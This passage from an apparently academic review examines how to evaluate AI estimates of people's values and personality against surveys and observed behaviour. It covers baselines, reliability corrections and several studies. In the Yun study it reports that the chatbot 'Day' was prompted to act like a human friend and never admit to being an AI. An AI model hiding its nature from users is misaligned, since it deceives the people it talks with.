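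Language models sometimes do better than a baseline that guesses the average or most common answer. In the newer simulations by Park and colleagues, the model matched 72.8% of GSS answers when it had both the interview and the person's other survey answers, while guessing the most common answer matched 59.3%. With only demographic information, the model matched 60.4%. On the economic games, none of the prompted simulations clearly beat the sample mean, however much the model knew about the person. The baseline is harder to beat on some material than on other material, and researchers can't know how hard it will be until they run it.

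A model also has default answers, which may or may not resemble the population average. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four older models answer a Big Five questionnaire on behalf of 125 Facebook users, with and without the users' posts. For openness, two of the models had a mean absolute error of 0.47 without the posts, while GPT-4 had an error of 0.50 with them. A no-text condition like this shows how much of the score comes from the model's default answers.

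Di Cursi and colleagues' main population baseline drew a score at random from the population's distribution. This made it weaker than it needed to be, because a random draw adds error of its own. If scores are normally distributed, the expected error is about 1.4 times that of always guessing the mean. They also included the mean as a baseline, which is the fairer comparison.

### How the two correlations are related

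Removing the average also makes the profile correlation and the across-person correlation more similar. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* (Allik, Borkenau and colleagues, 2015) studied 4,115 people from four European countries, each rated on 30 personality traits by themselves and by someone who knew them well. The mean profile correlation between the two ratings was 0.57. The researchers then standardised each trait, so that a score showed how far someone stood above or below others. The correlation fell to 0.41, which means that more than a quarter of the apparent agreement had come from people's resemblance to each other.

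The average across-person correlation and the average profile correlation converge because both are averages of the same products. When scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, Pearson's r is the average of the products of paired scores. These products can be put in a table with a row for each person and a column for each value, where each cell holds the AI's standardised score multiplied by the person's. The average of a column is the across-person correlation for that value, and the average of a row is that person's profile correlation. Averaging either set of correlations gives the average of the whole table. This holds exactly only if the researcher standardises both the rows and the columns, which takes several rounds because standardising one slightly disturbs the other.

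After standardising, a high mean of the column figures and a high mean of the row figures reflect the same success, so a study that reports both has reported one result twice. The separate figures are still useful, because the columns show which values the AI infers well and the rows show for which people. In a small study, though, standardising can exaggerate noise. If 20 people hardly differ on benevolence, dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns noise into large scores, so it is often safer to subtract the average without dividing.

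### The limit set by an unreliable baseline

Random error in the baseline lowers the correlation with it, even if the AI is right. Spearman proposed a correction for this attenuation in 1904:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the baseline × reliability of the AI's estimates)

Suppose that, across people, an AI's estimates of benevolence correlate at 0.40 with survey scores. If the survey has a reliability of 0.72 and the AI's estimates 0.78, the square root of their product is about 0.75 and the corrected correlation is 0.40/0.75 = 0.53. The formula also implies that the highest uncorrected correlation to expect with this survey is √0.72, or about 0.85, even for an AI that estimated everyone's true score exactly.

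The correction estimates how closely the AI's scores would track people's scores if neither had any random error. It doesn't improve the profile the AI gives any individual. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) offers a version for correcting a kappa instead of a correlation, based on the close link between the two. Cohen's kappa equals Pearson's r when the answers are yes-or-no and both sides say yes equally often.

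According to *Measured or Real?* (2026), the correction is valid only if the noise averages out to zero for everyone and the errors in the two measures are independent. Value studies can easily violate the second condition. If a wish to look good affects both what people say in the chats and how they answer the questionnaire, the shared error raises the correlation, but the formula corrects only for error that lowers it.

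The reliabilities must also cover the relevant sources of noise. Alpha doesn't capture changes from week to week, and rerunning the model on the same chats doesn't capture noise that may come from which chats the person happened to have that month. Park and colleagues ran their simulations twice and got almost identical answers, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on the GSS. A more demanding test would give the model two separate halves of someone's messages and compare the results.

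If reliability is poorly estimated, the correction can make a correlation less accurate. With the alpha of 0.18 that Yun and colleagues got for self-direction–thought, the formula would divide by √0.18 = 0.42 and turn an observed 0.45 into an impossible 1.06, even if the AI's estimates had no noise. *Measured or Real?* covers a comparison of two scores for images used to train a neural network, in which the corrected correlation exceeded 1 for 70 of 100 image classes.

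Testing the correction on simulated data, where the true correlation is known, is a sensible precaution. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) studied how to credit the individual steps in an AI's work. The formula was undefined wherever the estimated reliability was zero or less, which cut the sample from 37 cases to 22. After a preregistered simulation, the researchers withdrew their corrected bound and kept the correction only as a sensitivity analysis. A value study with a few dozen people should likewise report the uncorrected correlation as the main result and show how it would change under several plausible reliabilities.

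### People's own consistency as the yardstick

Researchers can also allow for an unreliable baseline by asking people the same questions twice. Park and colleagues had participants repeat the surveys and games after two weeks. According to Ahn and colleagues, the first version of the study reported that the simulations reproduced people's GSS answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own.

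Dividing an AI's score by people's consistency makes the score look better than it is, because even a simple guess scores well above zero. In the revised version, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers, and the best prompted simulation matched 72.8%, which is 92% of their consistency. Always giving the most common answer matched 59.3%, which is 75% of their consistency. A more informative figure is the share of the gap between that guess and participants' consistency that the AI closes, which is (72.8 − 59.3)/(79.5 − 59.3), or about two-thirds.

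Two research teams reached opposite views of the same simulated people because they used different statistics. Toubia and colleagues compared the simulations' accuracy with people's retest accuracy and judged the simulations good. Peng and colleagues correlated answers across people, question by question, and found that the simulations captured little of the difference between participants. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed Toubia and colleagues' evaluation and found that the language model reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, while predicting the average answer reached 92.6%.

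Computing a ratio for each person and then averaging can give even stranger results. For the Big Five, Park and colleagues' best simulation had a profile correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.95 for people's own retest, a ratio of 0.91. Yet the preregistered normalised score was 1.00, which would mean that the simulation was as good as the retest. This is probably because a few people with very inconsistent answers had very high ratios, which raised the average. The revised paper reports the raw scores next to the retest scores in the main text and puts the ratios in the appendix.

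Spearman's correction doesn't apply to percentage agreement, so Park and colleagues computed correlations for the GSS questions with ordered answers and corrected those. The best prompted simulation had a correlation of 0.64, which rose to 0.74 after correction.

An AI's estimates can correlate with people's answers more strongly than those answers correlate on retest, because both of a person's answers contain noise, whereas a good estimate might contain very little. In a dataset used by Ahn and colleagues, 2,058 people answered some of the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. After the average answer to each question was subtracted, the correlation between the two occasions was 0.61. About 61% of the variance in how people differed from the average was therefore stable, so a perfect predictor could explain 61% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of √0.61 = 0.78.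 For the same reason, dividing an AI's correlation by the retest correlation, instead of by its square root, overcorrects for the noise in people's answers.

This ceiling helps show whether a poor result is due to an unreliable baseline. The language model explained 5.3% of the variance, about 9% of what was possible, so most of what it missed was real variation rather than noise. Some of the missing information was in the background records it had read, since a simple regression on the same records explained 15.4%, although the regression had the advantage of being trained on other participants' answers to each question.

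Ahn and colleagues further split the 61.2 points of the stable part into 6.4 from some people giving higher answers in general and 54.8 from how people responded to particular questions. Within-person centring removes the general tendency and keeps the question-specific part, which is what a value profile describes. The language model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part.

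The interval between the two surveys affects the benchmark. If it is too short, people may remember their answers; if it is too long, their views may change. On 108 of 131 GSS questions, participants in Park and colleagues' study were more consistent over two weeks than earlier research on panels interviewed two years apart would suggest.

### Few people, many values

An across-person correlation of 0.50 from 20 people has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. With 200 people, the interval would run from about 0.39 to 0.60. A single person's profile correlation over 19 values is also imprecise. If it is 0.60, the interval runs from roughly 0.20 to 0.83, and even that range assumes the values are independent, although neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle are related.

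Treating every answer as independent makes a small study look larger than it is. Twenty people who answer 57 items produce 1,140 pairs of answers to compare. If the AI has misread someone, it will probably be wrong about several of that person's items. If the errors for one person correlate at only 0.1, the 1,140 pairs provide about as much information as 173 independent pairs. Allik and colleagues repeat an estimate that 11 people rated on 30 traits give as much statistical power as 300 people in a correlation between two traits. That estimate is too optimistic for values because errors about the same person are correlated, and 11 people are a poor basis for a claim about people in general.

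Resampling whole people avoids this mistake. In a person-level bootstrap, the researcher draws participants at random with replacement, keeps each person's answers together, recomputes the statistic and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. With only 20 people, this interval tends to be somewhat too narrow. Alternatively, a mixed model, which Koo and colleagues used for their repeated judgements, separately estimates how much people differ from one another and how much answers vary within a person.

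To show that an AI beats the average-profile guesser, the researcher should bootstrap the difference between their scores on the same people. The AI and the guesser both score poorly on people who answer erratically, and taking the difference cancels much of that shared variation. If the claim extends to questions outside the survey, the researcher should resample the questions too. Park and colleagues resampled both people and questions, and found that their best prompted simulation agreed more with the person than with a prediction from demographics alone, by 3.6 percentage points (interval 1.1 to 6.1).

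Testing 19 values separately raises the risk of false positives. If an AI had no ability and the tests were independent, there would be a 62% chance that at least one value came out significant at the 5% level. *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* controlled the false discovery rate, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. A small study can also test the four broad groups of values first and treat the tests of the 19 individual values as exploratory.

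Studies should also report missing results. A correlation is undefined if either profile is flat, so the person drops out of the average without notice. In the study by Park and colleagues, this removed up to six of the 1,052 people from the simulations' Big Five results and up to 28 from their results for the games.

### Comparing whole distributions

An AI can have a low average error by doing well on typical people and badly on everyone else. Di Cursi and colleagues therefore computed the error separately for the lowest quarter of scorers, the middle half and the highest quarter. GPT-4's average error on openness was 0.50, but it was about 1.1 for the lowest quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the highest quarter. The typical participant in this sample scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that rates nearly everyone as open will look accurate on average despite large errors for the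 least open people.

Even a good estimator can make larger errors at the extremes. When evidence is limited, the best estimate lies closer to the average than the true score does, so good estimates vary less than the true scores. Park and colleagues measured this difference in variation by dividing the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. The ratio was 0.70 for simulations from demographics and 0.87 for those from interviews and surveys. Decision trees trained on other participants' answers reached 0.85, so the simulations from interviews and surveys varied about as much as one can expect from a good predictor.

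Earth mover's distance compares the full spread of answers to an item. It is the smallest average number of steps that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, 20% of people might answer 4, 60% answer 5 and 20% answer 6, while the model answers 5 for everyone. The means are identical, but 40% of the answers would have to move one step, so the distance is 0.4. Park and colleagues found an average distance of 0.31 for simulations based on demographics, 0.16 for those based on interviews and surveys, and 0.03 between people's own answers two weeks apart.

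These measures suit an AI that has to describe a group, but they can't show that it understands individuals, because shuffling its estimates among people leaves the distribution unchanged. Making the distribution more accurate can even make the estimates of individuals worse. In one dataset that Ahn and colleagues analysed, training a model on people's answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the share of variance it recovered in how individuals respond to particular questions fell from 4.3% to 1.7%.

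An AI can get the distribution of each value right and still get the relations between values wrong. In people's GSS answers, the average strength of the correlation between two questions was 0.12. It was 0.21 in the best prompted simulation by Park and colleagues and 0.36 in the simulation from demographics, because the model linked people's attitudes too closely. An AI that infers someone's respect for tradition from her respect for rules would make the same mistake with values. Its results would form a cleaner circle than real answers do, so a study that uses the circle to check validity should compare both the size and the direction of the correlations with those in human data.

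An AI can also give a probability for each possible answer instead of a single score. The Brier score measures the squared distance between those probabilities and the answer the person gave. The Brier skill score compares that result with the result of a forecaster who always gives the sample's distribution of answers. This average-profile guesser has a skill of 0, and a perfect forecast has a skill of 1. Park and colleagues computed the skill score for 200 participants and found 0.03 with demographics, 0.21 with interviews, and 0.28 with both interviews and surveys.

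## How AI estimates compare with survey answers

Yun and colleagues studied how people react when an AI describes their values, and they caution that their accuracy figures are only descriptive. But the figures cover every item of the PVQ-RR, so they show in some detail where a model that has read a person's casual chats agrees with that person's own answers.

### A month of chat with Day

Yun and colleagues recruited 20 people through personal and professional networks. They were 20 to 29 years old and reported 15 cultural identities between them. Participants had to complete at least eight five-minute sessions, but most did far more. On average, they sent 159 messages to Day over 24 days and spent 3.3 hours chatting.

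Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Its main prompt told it to act like a human friend, bring up new topics and never admit to being an AI, and it didn't mention values. Yun and colleagues hoped that values would come up in talk about ordinary days, because people may perform when asked about their values directly. According to the appendix, however, another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the user's earlier messages at the start of each session and wrote a conversation strategy for Day. One of the two prompts for this task included a question about the user's "core motivations, fears, values", so some conversations may have focused on values more than the main prompt suggests.

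Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Claude, also predicted the survey answers. For each of the 57 items, it had to answer as if it were the user, giving a score from 1 to 6, a confidence level and supporting evidence from the chats. It had to give a score even if the chats contained nothing relevant.

Participants filled in the PVQ-RR themselves and were told to answer as they are, not as they would like to be. Yun and colleagues then drew two value profiles for each person, one from the survey and one from the model's answers, as radar charts with one spoke per value. In an interview, participants compared unlabelled charts in pairs: their survey chart against an inverted copy, the model's chart against an inverted copy, and finally the survey chart against the model's. They saw the labels and read the model's reasons for each answer only after these comparisons.

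In the final comparison, 15 of the 20 participants (75%) thought the survey chart represented their values better. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. Memory may have biased participants toward the survey chart, since someone who remembers giving wealth a low rating can look for the chart that shows it. Of the five who chose the model's chart, at least three saw problems with their survey answers, including one who had found that the answer to several items depended on the situation.

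In another part of the interview, participants rated how much various AI-written answers sounded like them, again without knowing how the model had produced each answer. On questions they had written themselves, such as "What does love mean to you?", answers based on a participant's chats averaged 4.8 out of 6. Answers based only on the 19 survey scores averaged almost as high, at 4.6, even though the month of chats also showed the model how the person writes. Answers based on a random profile still averaged 3.7, so pleasant, general statements sound somewhat like most people.

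### Agreement on single answers

The model gave the same answer as the participant 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. About 16% of its answers were off by three points or more. Quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.01 to 0.48 across the 19 values, with an unweighted mean of about 0.25. The table shows the values with the two highest and four lowest kappas.

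| Value | Exact agreement | Within one point | Kappa | Alpha, people | Alpha, AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Power–resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| Security–societal | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Self-direction–thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

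Self-direction–thought has the lowest kappa, although three-quarters of the model's answers were within one point. Its items are about forming one's own views, developing one's own opinions and figuring things out for oneself. Most people in their twenties would probably say that all of this is like them, so a model can guess their answers without reading their chats. Guesses that would fit almost anyone don't raise kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

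The published percentages allow a rough check. For self-direction–thought, the average squared gap between the model's answer and the person's was about 1.46. A kappa of 0.01 implies that shuffling the model's answers at random would have raised this gap only to about 1.48. For humility, the average squared gap was at least 3.1, but shuffling would have raised it to at least 6.0. The model made bigger errors on humility, but its answers there followed real differences. Some of those may be differences between the three items rather than between people, because a model can do better than shuffled answers partly by predicting which item most people rate lower.

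The survey's low reliability for self-direction–thought partly explains the model's poor estimates of that value, but people answered consistently on societal security and face, and the model still did hardly better than chance on both.

The model's estimates can be internally consistent and still disagree with people's survey answers. Its median alpha was 0.78, compared with 0.72 for people, and it was more consistent than people on 8 of the 19 values. Yun and colleagues take this as a sign that, for roughly half of the values, conversations can yield assessments about as internally consistent as a validated survey. But on societal security, the model had an alpha of 0.79 and a kappa of only 0.08.

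The negative alpha for power–resources is harder to judge. The model distinguished between wanting the power that money brings, wanting to be wealthy and wanting to own expensive things as a display of wealth, whereas participants who endorsed one tended to endorse the others. The survey averages the three items, which assumes that they go together, but the model could be right about a person who wants money and would hate to show it off.

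The model tended to overrate self-direction and underrate tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect this leaning comes from its training data, and they recommend calibrating its estimate of each value against people's own reports.

The percentages also don't fit the sample size. Twenty people answering three items per value would give 60 answers, but exact agreement of 46.0% on achievement would require 27.6 matching answers out of 60. Matching 29 out of 63 gives 46.0%, and all the other percentages fit 63 too, which means there were 21 profiles. Yun and colleagues don't explain the extra one, which might be a duplicate or a test profile. It can't have moved any percentage by more than five points.

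### What the correlation of 0.58 refers to

Yun and colleagues also report a Spearman correlation of about 0.58 between the model's estimates and the survey. They describe it as "aggregated" and "at the value level" but don't say how they computed it. They may have averaged the participants' profile correlations, computed one correlation over all person-value pairs, or correlated the group's average scores on the 19 values.

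If Yun and colleagues used group averages, the 0.58 correlation doesn't measure accuracy for individuals. In the other two cases it does reflect individual profiles, but guessing the average profile for everyone would also do well, and they didn't test that baseline. Each kappa compares answers on a single value, so knowing the usual order of values doesn't raise it. That is probably why the correlation looks moderate and the average kappa looks poor.

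### Why the model and the person disagreed

The model gave a reason for every score, so participants could often work out what had gone wrong. Yun and colleagues describe such cases but don't count them.

One man had never mentioned national security, and the model treated his silence as indifference. Another man hadn't discussed it explicitly either, but the model gave him a 5, which matched his own answer. It inferred this from related things he had talked about, namely his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. He was pleased that it hadn't portrayed him as a mindless flag-waver. For the first man the model had no evidence, so the only correct response would have been to give no score, which the prompt didn't allow.

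The model read too much into a detail when it based the low wealth score on a cheap kebab. It made the same mistake with a man who enjoyed "psychoanalysing" Day and provoking interesting reactions. It inferred that power over other people was important to him and gave him a 5, while he had given himself a 2. He recognised the behaviour and the tone, but said he was only curious.

On the value that Schwartz calls face, the model confused private embarrassment with concern for public image. One item says it is important to a woman that no one should ever shame her. A participant had told Day that she exists as if she were embarrassed to exist, and the model estimated her answer as 6 with 95% confidence. She had answered 3, because she doesn't really care what other people think of her. Another participant also objected that the model had treated his self-inflicted shame as a fear of public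 humiliation.

Finally, the woman who had misread several survey items found that the model had understood the ones about leadership correctly.

The AI made errors in the cases involving silence, the kebab and the confusion over shame, whereas the misread items are errors in the baseline. For the historian who cares about nature but does little for it, neither the AI nor the survey answer is necessarily wrong. The 30.1% and 63.6% figures include all of these cases, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from AI errors, especially because participants judged these cases after reading the model's often persuasive reasons.

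### Personality from interviews and guided conversation

Casual chat may contain too little evidence about most values. Personality studies give some idea of whether better material helps, because they also compare a model's estimates with a questionnaire, though they measure traits (how people tend to think, feel and behave) rather than values (what matters to them).

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews with 555 US adults about recent emotional and social experiences. In the same session, the interviewees completed the BFI-10, a ten-item questionnaire on the Big Five traits. Three models estimated the answers of the 518 people with complete scores. The highest correlation between estimated and actual answers for any item was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy", and the highest for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness. Asking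 the models to reason step by step didn't make them more accurate.

Here too, the results looked better when near misses counted as agreement. Most rates of agreement within one point were above 70%, but kappa was mostly below 0.10. These kappas aren't directly comparable with those of Yun and colleagues, because standard Cohen's kappa counts near misses as disagreements. The correlations don't have that problem, and they were also low.

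Zhu and colleagues also ran one of the models three times and got almost the same trait scores each time, with perfect reliability for conscientiousness. The scores evidently reflected something stable in the interviews, but it wasn't what the questionnaire measures.

Some correlations were negative. For "has few artistic interests", one model's correlation was −0.18, which is too far from zero to be chance with 518 people. A lack of evidence would have produced a correlation near zero. The item is negatively worded, so a reversed score might explain the result, but the model may also have misread the evidence.

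More text helped only up to a point. With 100 tokens of an interview (fewer than 100 words), most correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 tokens they rose to as much as 0.22, and the full transcripts did no better. Interviews can give better estimates than these. Park and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 for the same five traits, using two-hour interviews and a much newer model. Zhu and colleagues' baseline, the BFI-10, probably also lowered their correlations, because it has only two items per trait.

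Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had the AI ask questions designed to bring out each trait. Their 33 participants had 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, four for each trait, and then filled in the IPIP-50, which has ten items per trait. A separate model scored all the transcripts together. Its scores correlated with the questionnaire results at 0.58 for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness.

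These are clearly better than Zhu and colleagues' results, but with only 33 people they are imprecise. The interval for extraversion runs from about 0.30 to 0.77, and the one for agreeableness from about 0.04 to 0.64. The conversations were also more like a questionnaire than casual chat is. One question was whether the participant would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. Someone who answers that is more or less reporting their own extraversion, so the correlation partly compares two self-reports. Everyone had the conversations before filling in the questionnaire, and talking about themselves 20 times may have influenced their answers.

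Matšenas and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods' average scores for conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism, but this doesn't justify calling the methods statistically equivalent for those traits. A sample of 33 can easily miss a real difference, and averages can match despite large errors about individuals if those errors cancel out. Extraversion had the highest correlation between the methods even though its averages differed significantly, which shows that the match between averages and the correlation have little to do with each other.

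Participants rated both profiles at about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, with no significant difference on any trait. Two profiles that agree only moderately can therefore seem about equally accurate to the person they describe. Thirteen of the 20 participants in Yun and colleagues' study finished it believing that AI can understand human values, but for this reason their belief is weak evidence that it can.

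### From some survey answers to others

A model can also start from survey answers instead of conversation. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, October 2026) used the World Values Survey answers of 5,652 people in the US and the UK. The researchers turned each question into a choice between statements, such as that religion is or is not important in the respondent's life. They trained their system on 3,956 of these people and tested it on 848 others. For each person in the test, the system read about 130 answers and predicted the remaining 86 or so. The person's actual answers to those questions served as the baseline.

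The system compresses a person's answers into 32 numbers, a kind of value profile without named values. Xu and colleagues compared predictions made using that person's own profile with predictions made using someone else's or no individual profile.

| Prediction based on | All questions | Questions that divide people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person's own profile | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| The population only | 72.7% | 58.7% |
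| Another person's profile | 70.2% | 55.1% |

Using a person's profile of 32 numbers improved predictions by 6.2 points over using population data alone, and by about twice that on questions where people disagree. Using a stranger's profile gave worse predictions than using no profile, so the 32 numbers capture something about the individual. On a second survey, about opinions and general beliefs about the world, the person's own profile added only 1.8 points.

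The system also learned a distinction between people that extends beyond its training questions. UK respondents had separately completed a moral foundations questionnaire that the system was never given. The main dimension along which the system distinguished people correlated at 0.49 with how much these respondents cared about loyalty, authority and purity.

These accuracies come from a small specialised network, not a language model. Xu and colleagues also used the profiles to adjust the internal workings of Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, which then predicted 64.9% of the answers correctly. Putting the person's answers into the prompt instead gave 62.3%. Both are below the 72.7% from knowing only the population. A larger, newer model might well do better, but Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared a language model with the average answer.

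The most practical result is that the system needs few questions. It chose each question based on the earlier answers and stopped when another was expected to add little. After about 8 of 131 questions, it had 93.5% of the improvement that the whole set would have brought. But that improvement is small. In the main experiment, a full profile raised the language model's accuracy by only 1.6 points over a population profile.

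These percentages can't be compared with the 30.1% of Yun and colleagues, because random guessing gets half the answers right when there are two options. The task is also easier because a person's response habits, such as a tendency to agree, affect both the answers the system reads and the answers it predicts. Xu and colleagues warn that survey answers aren't behaviour, and this survey doesn't rank a person's values.

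### Values in text without a questionnaire

Researchers often have plenty of text but no way to survey the people who wrote it. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) estimated values from 791 blogs whose writers had answered no questionnaire. GPT-3.5 Turbo first broke each blog into short statements of what the blogger appreciates, wants or believes. A version of Llama 3 8B that the researchers had trained for this then judged whether each statement supported or opposed each of Schwartz's ten original values. The blogger's score for each value was the average of these judgements.

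The second model classified single sentences well. On 200 questionnaire items about values that weren't in its training data, it was 90.0% accurate at identifying whether an item was relevant to a value and 91.5% accurate at identifying whether the item supported or opposed that value. Always answering "supports" would have been right for 73% of the items. But questionnaire items express values as plainly as possible, which bloggers seldom do.

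To test the scores for whole people, Ye and colleagues compared each author's overall score with the single judgements behind it. They found that 86.6% of the judgements pointed the same way as the score, and they take this as a sign of stability. However, the score is the average of those same judgements, so most of them are bound to agree with it. Nearly all the values also have a usual direction. Most statements about achievement supported it, for example, and most about conformity opposed it. By Ye and colleagues' published counts, giving every author the same verdict on each value would match 84.5% of the judgements, about two points less than the individual scores do.

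Ye and colleagues also compared their scores with those from an established dictionary method, which counts words associated with each value. Correlations for the same value ranged from about 0.00 for power and hedonism to 0.14 for achievement. Some correlations between different values were just as high. For instance, the dictionary's score for power correlated at 0.13 with the new method's score for achievement but at about 0.00 with its score for power. The dictionary may be at fault because, as Ye and colleagues point out, it can count the word "money" as a sign of valuing power when the author has only picked some up. But if the dictionary is that unreliable, agreement with it would have been weak evidence for the new method.

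The remaining evidence concerns groups. When Ye and colleagues mapped the scores, related values mostly lay near each other, although some were out of place. Men and women also differed in the directions that earlier research had found. An AI could produce both results by relying on the theory and the typical differences between men and women, and still misjudge many of the bloggers. Researchers could measure how often that happens with a new sample of bloggers who also fill in the PVQ-RR.

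## Observed behaviour as the baseline

The historian who cares about nature but does little for it scores high on universalism–nature in a survey, but would score low on a record of her conduct. Such a record of enacted values suits an AI that has to predict what people will do. It also suits one that sees people act but seldom hears them talk, such as the robots Yun and colleagues suggest it for.

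### From acts to a value profile

Suppose a robot helps an older man at home, and researchers want to infer his value profile from how he uses it. They first choose behaviours that might reveal a value and happen often enough to measure. He might lend the robot to a neighbour, or do a hard task without asking for its help. The researchers then link each behaviour to a value, ideally before they see his data. Lending the robot could count towards benevolence–caring, and doing the task alone towards self-direction–action.

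Personality researchers developed a version of this called the act-frequency approach, and Anat Bardi and Shalom Schwartz adapted it to values in 2003. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers pick behaviours that they expect to express mainly one value and measure how often people perform them. For conformity–rules, one such behaviour is paying the full fare when one could get away without paying.

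Common sense can be wrong about which values a behaviour reflects. Skimina and colleagues asked 703 Polish people how often they had done 209 everyday things. Donating to charity correlated at only 0.05 with universalism–concern and at −0.01 with benevolence–caring, but at 0.13 with tradition. Perhaps these participants, most of them Catholic, were thinking of church collections. Going fishing or hunting correlated with universalism–nature at 0.14, slightly more than picking up litter (0.10). A researcher relying on common sense would have scored the donors as caring about strangers and those who fished or hunted as indifferent to nature.

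Raw counts also mislead, because people differ in their opportunities. If one woman takes the train on 9 of 10 long trips and another on 18 of 40, the second has taken the train more times, but the first is twice as likely to choose it. Unlike most frequency scales, the questionnaire that Yang and colleagues gave to members of ethnic minorities in Southwest China let respondents distinguish between never doing something and never having had the chance.

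Researchers need to make a similar correction for the sacrifice a choice involves. A ten-euro donation is a larger sacrifice for a student than for a surgeon, and taking the train is stronger evidence of someone's values if it doubles the journey time. Researchers can compare people for whom the choice would be a similar sacrifice, or estimate how much the size of the sacrifice affects the choice and adjust for it.

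In a second study by Skimina and colleagues, participants described 31% of their activities as imposed by other people or by circumstances. The researchers left these out, assuming that they don't reflect a person's true values. That makes sense for most values but less so for conformity, since someone who readily does what others impose may be expressing that value.

Finally, the researchers standardise each behaviour across people, because nearly everyone washes dishes and few people write poetry. They then average the behaviours linked to each value and subtract the person's mean over all values, which removes differences in how active people are in general. They need data from many occasions because any single act depends heavily on the situation. If a person's acts on different occasions correlate at only 0.10, ten occasions give a score with a reliability of 0.53 and thirty give 0.77.

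### Who records the conduct

The easiest record of behaviour to collect is people's own memory of it. Skimina and colleagues' participants rated how often they had done each of the 209 acts, from "never in my life" to "more than ten times in the past year". Most people can probably do this fairly accurately, but someone who prays once a month gets the same score as someone who prays every morning.

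People rely less on memory when they are asked about their behaviour several times a day. In the second study, an app asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes. On average, they answered about 37 of the 49 prompts. The missing quarter may not be random, because people are less likely to respond during an argument or a party than while watching television.

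Acts that people recall and acts that they report through an app are both self-reports. The person decides what to mention and how to describe it, so an AI that matches such a record has matched another self-description. Myyry, Helkama and colleagues (2021), in *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, note that people like to appear consistent, so values are more closely related to the behaviour people report than to what they actually do or what others report about them.

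Partners and friends don't have the same stake in a person's self-image as the person does, but they see only part of what the person does. Myyry and colleagues asked 758 students about morally relevant behaviour, and one of the four groups of behaviours they found was secret transgressions, which a friend would mostly miss. A partner may also know what someone claims to value and fill gaps in memory to match.

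When people make choices with real stakes, researchers can observe what they do instead of relying on someone to report it. For example, researchers can give people money to divide between themselves and a stranger. Everyone then has the same opportunity to give, at the same price, which solves two of the problems with everyday behaviour. But participants in a laboratory know that someone is watching, and a few such choices cover only a tiny part of what they value.

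Logs of purchases, journeys or commands to a robot can cover months of ordinary life without relying on anyone's memory. They are the strongest of these records as observations of behaviour. But they miss anything that leaves no trace, several people may share an account, and people who know about the log may behave differently. They also don't show why people acted as they did. Chat logs differ from the others because they mainly record the values people express.

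### How closely values and conduct match

Bardi and Schwartz tested whether people who hold a value more strongly also do more of the things that express it. For each of the ten original values, the behaviours chosen in advance to express it correlated most strongly with that value. These correlations were stronger for stimulation, tradition and hedonism than for benevolence, security, achievement and conformity. *Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?* (Young and West, 2010) reports that they exceeded 0.62 for tradition, hedonism and stimulation.

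Those figures come from students who rated their own behaviour. According to Young and West, the association remained strong when partners or peers rated the behaviour instead. Myyry and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that values are more closely related to self-reported behaviour than to behaviour reported by others. Both descriptions can be true if the association weakened but didn't disappear. That would mean the values people claim are visible to those around them, though less so than to themselves.

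One explanation for the weak links between values and behaviour is social pressure. If everyone is expected to help their friends, people who care little about benevolence will help too, and their conduct will reveal less about their values. Yang and colleagues report that a later test in four countries supported this explanation only in Italy, and they found no sign of it in their own data.

Skimina and colleagues started from a general list of everyday activities, because choosing behaviours for their link to a value makes a strong correlation more likely. Participants answered the PVQ-RR about two weeks after reporting their behaviour, to make them less likely to match their answers to what they had reported. The researchers centred the value scores and adjusted for age and gender. Most correlations between values and single acts were weak. The strongest were for tradition, such as 0.37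 with following religious programmes on radio or television, and for self-direction–thought, such as 0.32 with buying a book.

For each value, Skimina and colleagues also combined the ten acts that correlated with it most strongly. The combined correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.45 and averaged 0.32, but they are probably too high, because the researchers selected the acts and computed the correlations in the same data. Even if a value were unrelated to all 209 acts, the ten best would each correlate with it at about 0.09 by chance in a sample of this size. Ten independent acts of that kind would give a combined correlation of about 0.28. Everyday acts overlap, which lowers this figure, but it is still a reason to distrust the correlations of 0.25 for face and universalism–tolerance. The correlations of 0.45 for tradition and self-direction–thought are more convincing. Choosing the acts in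 one half of the sample and testing them in the other would have avoided the problem.

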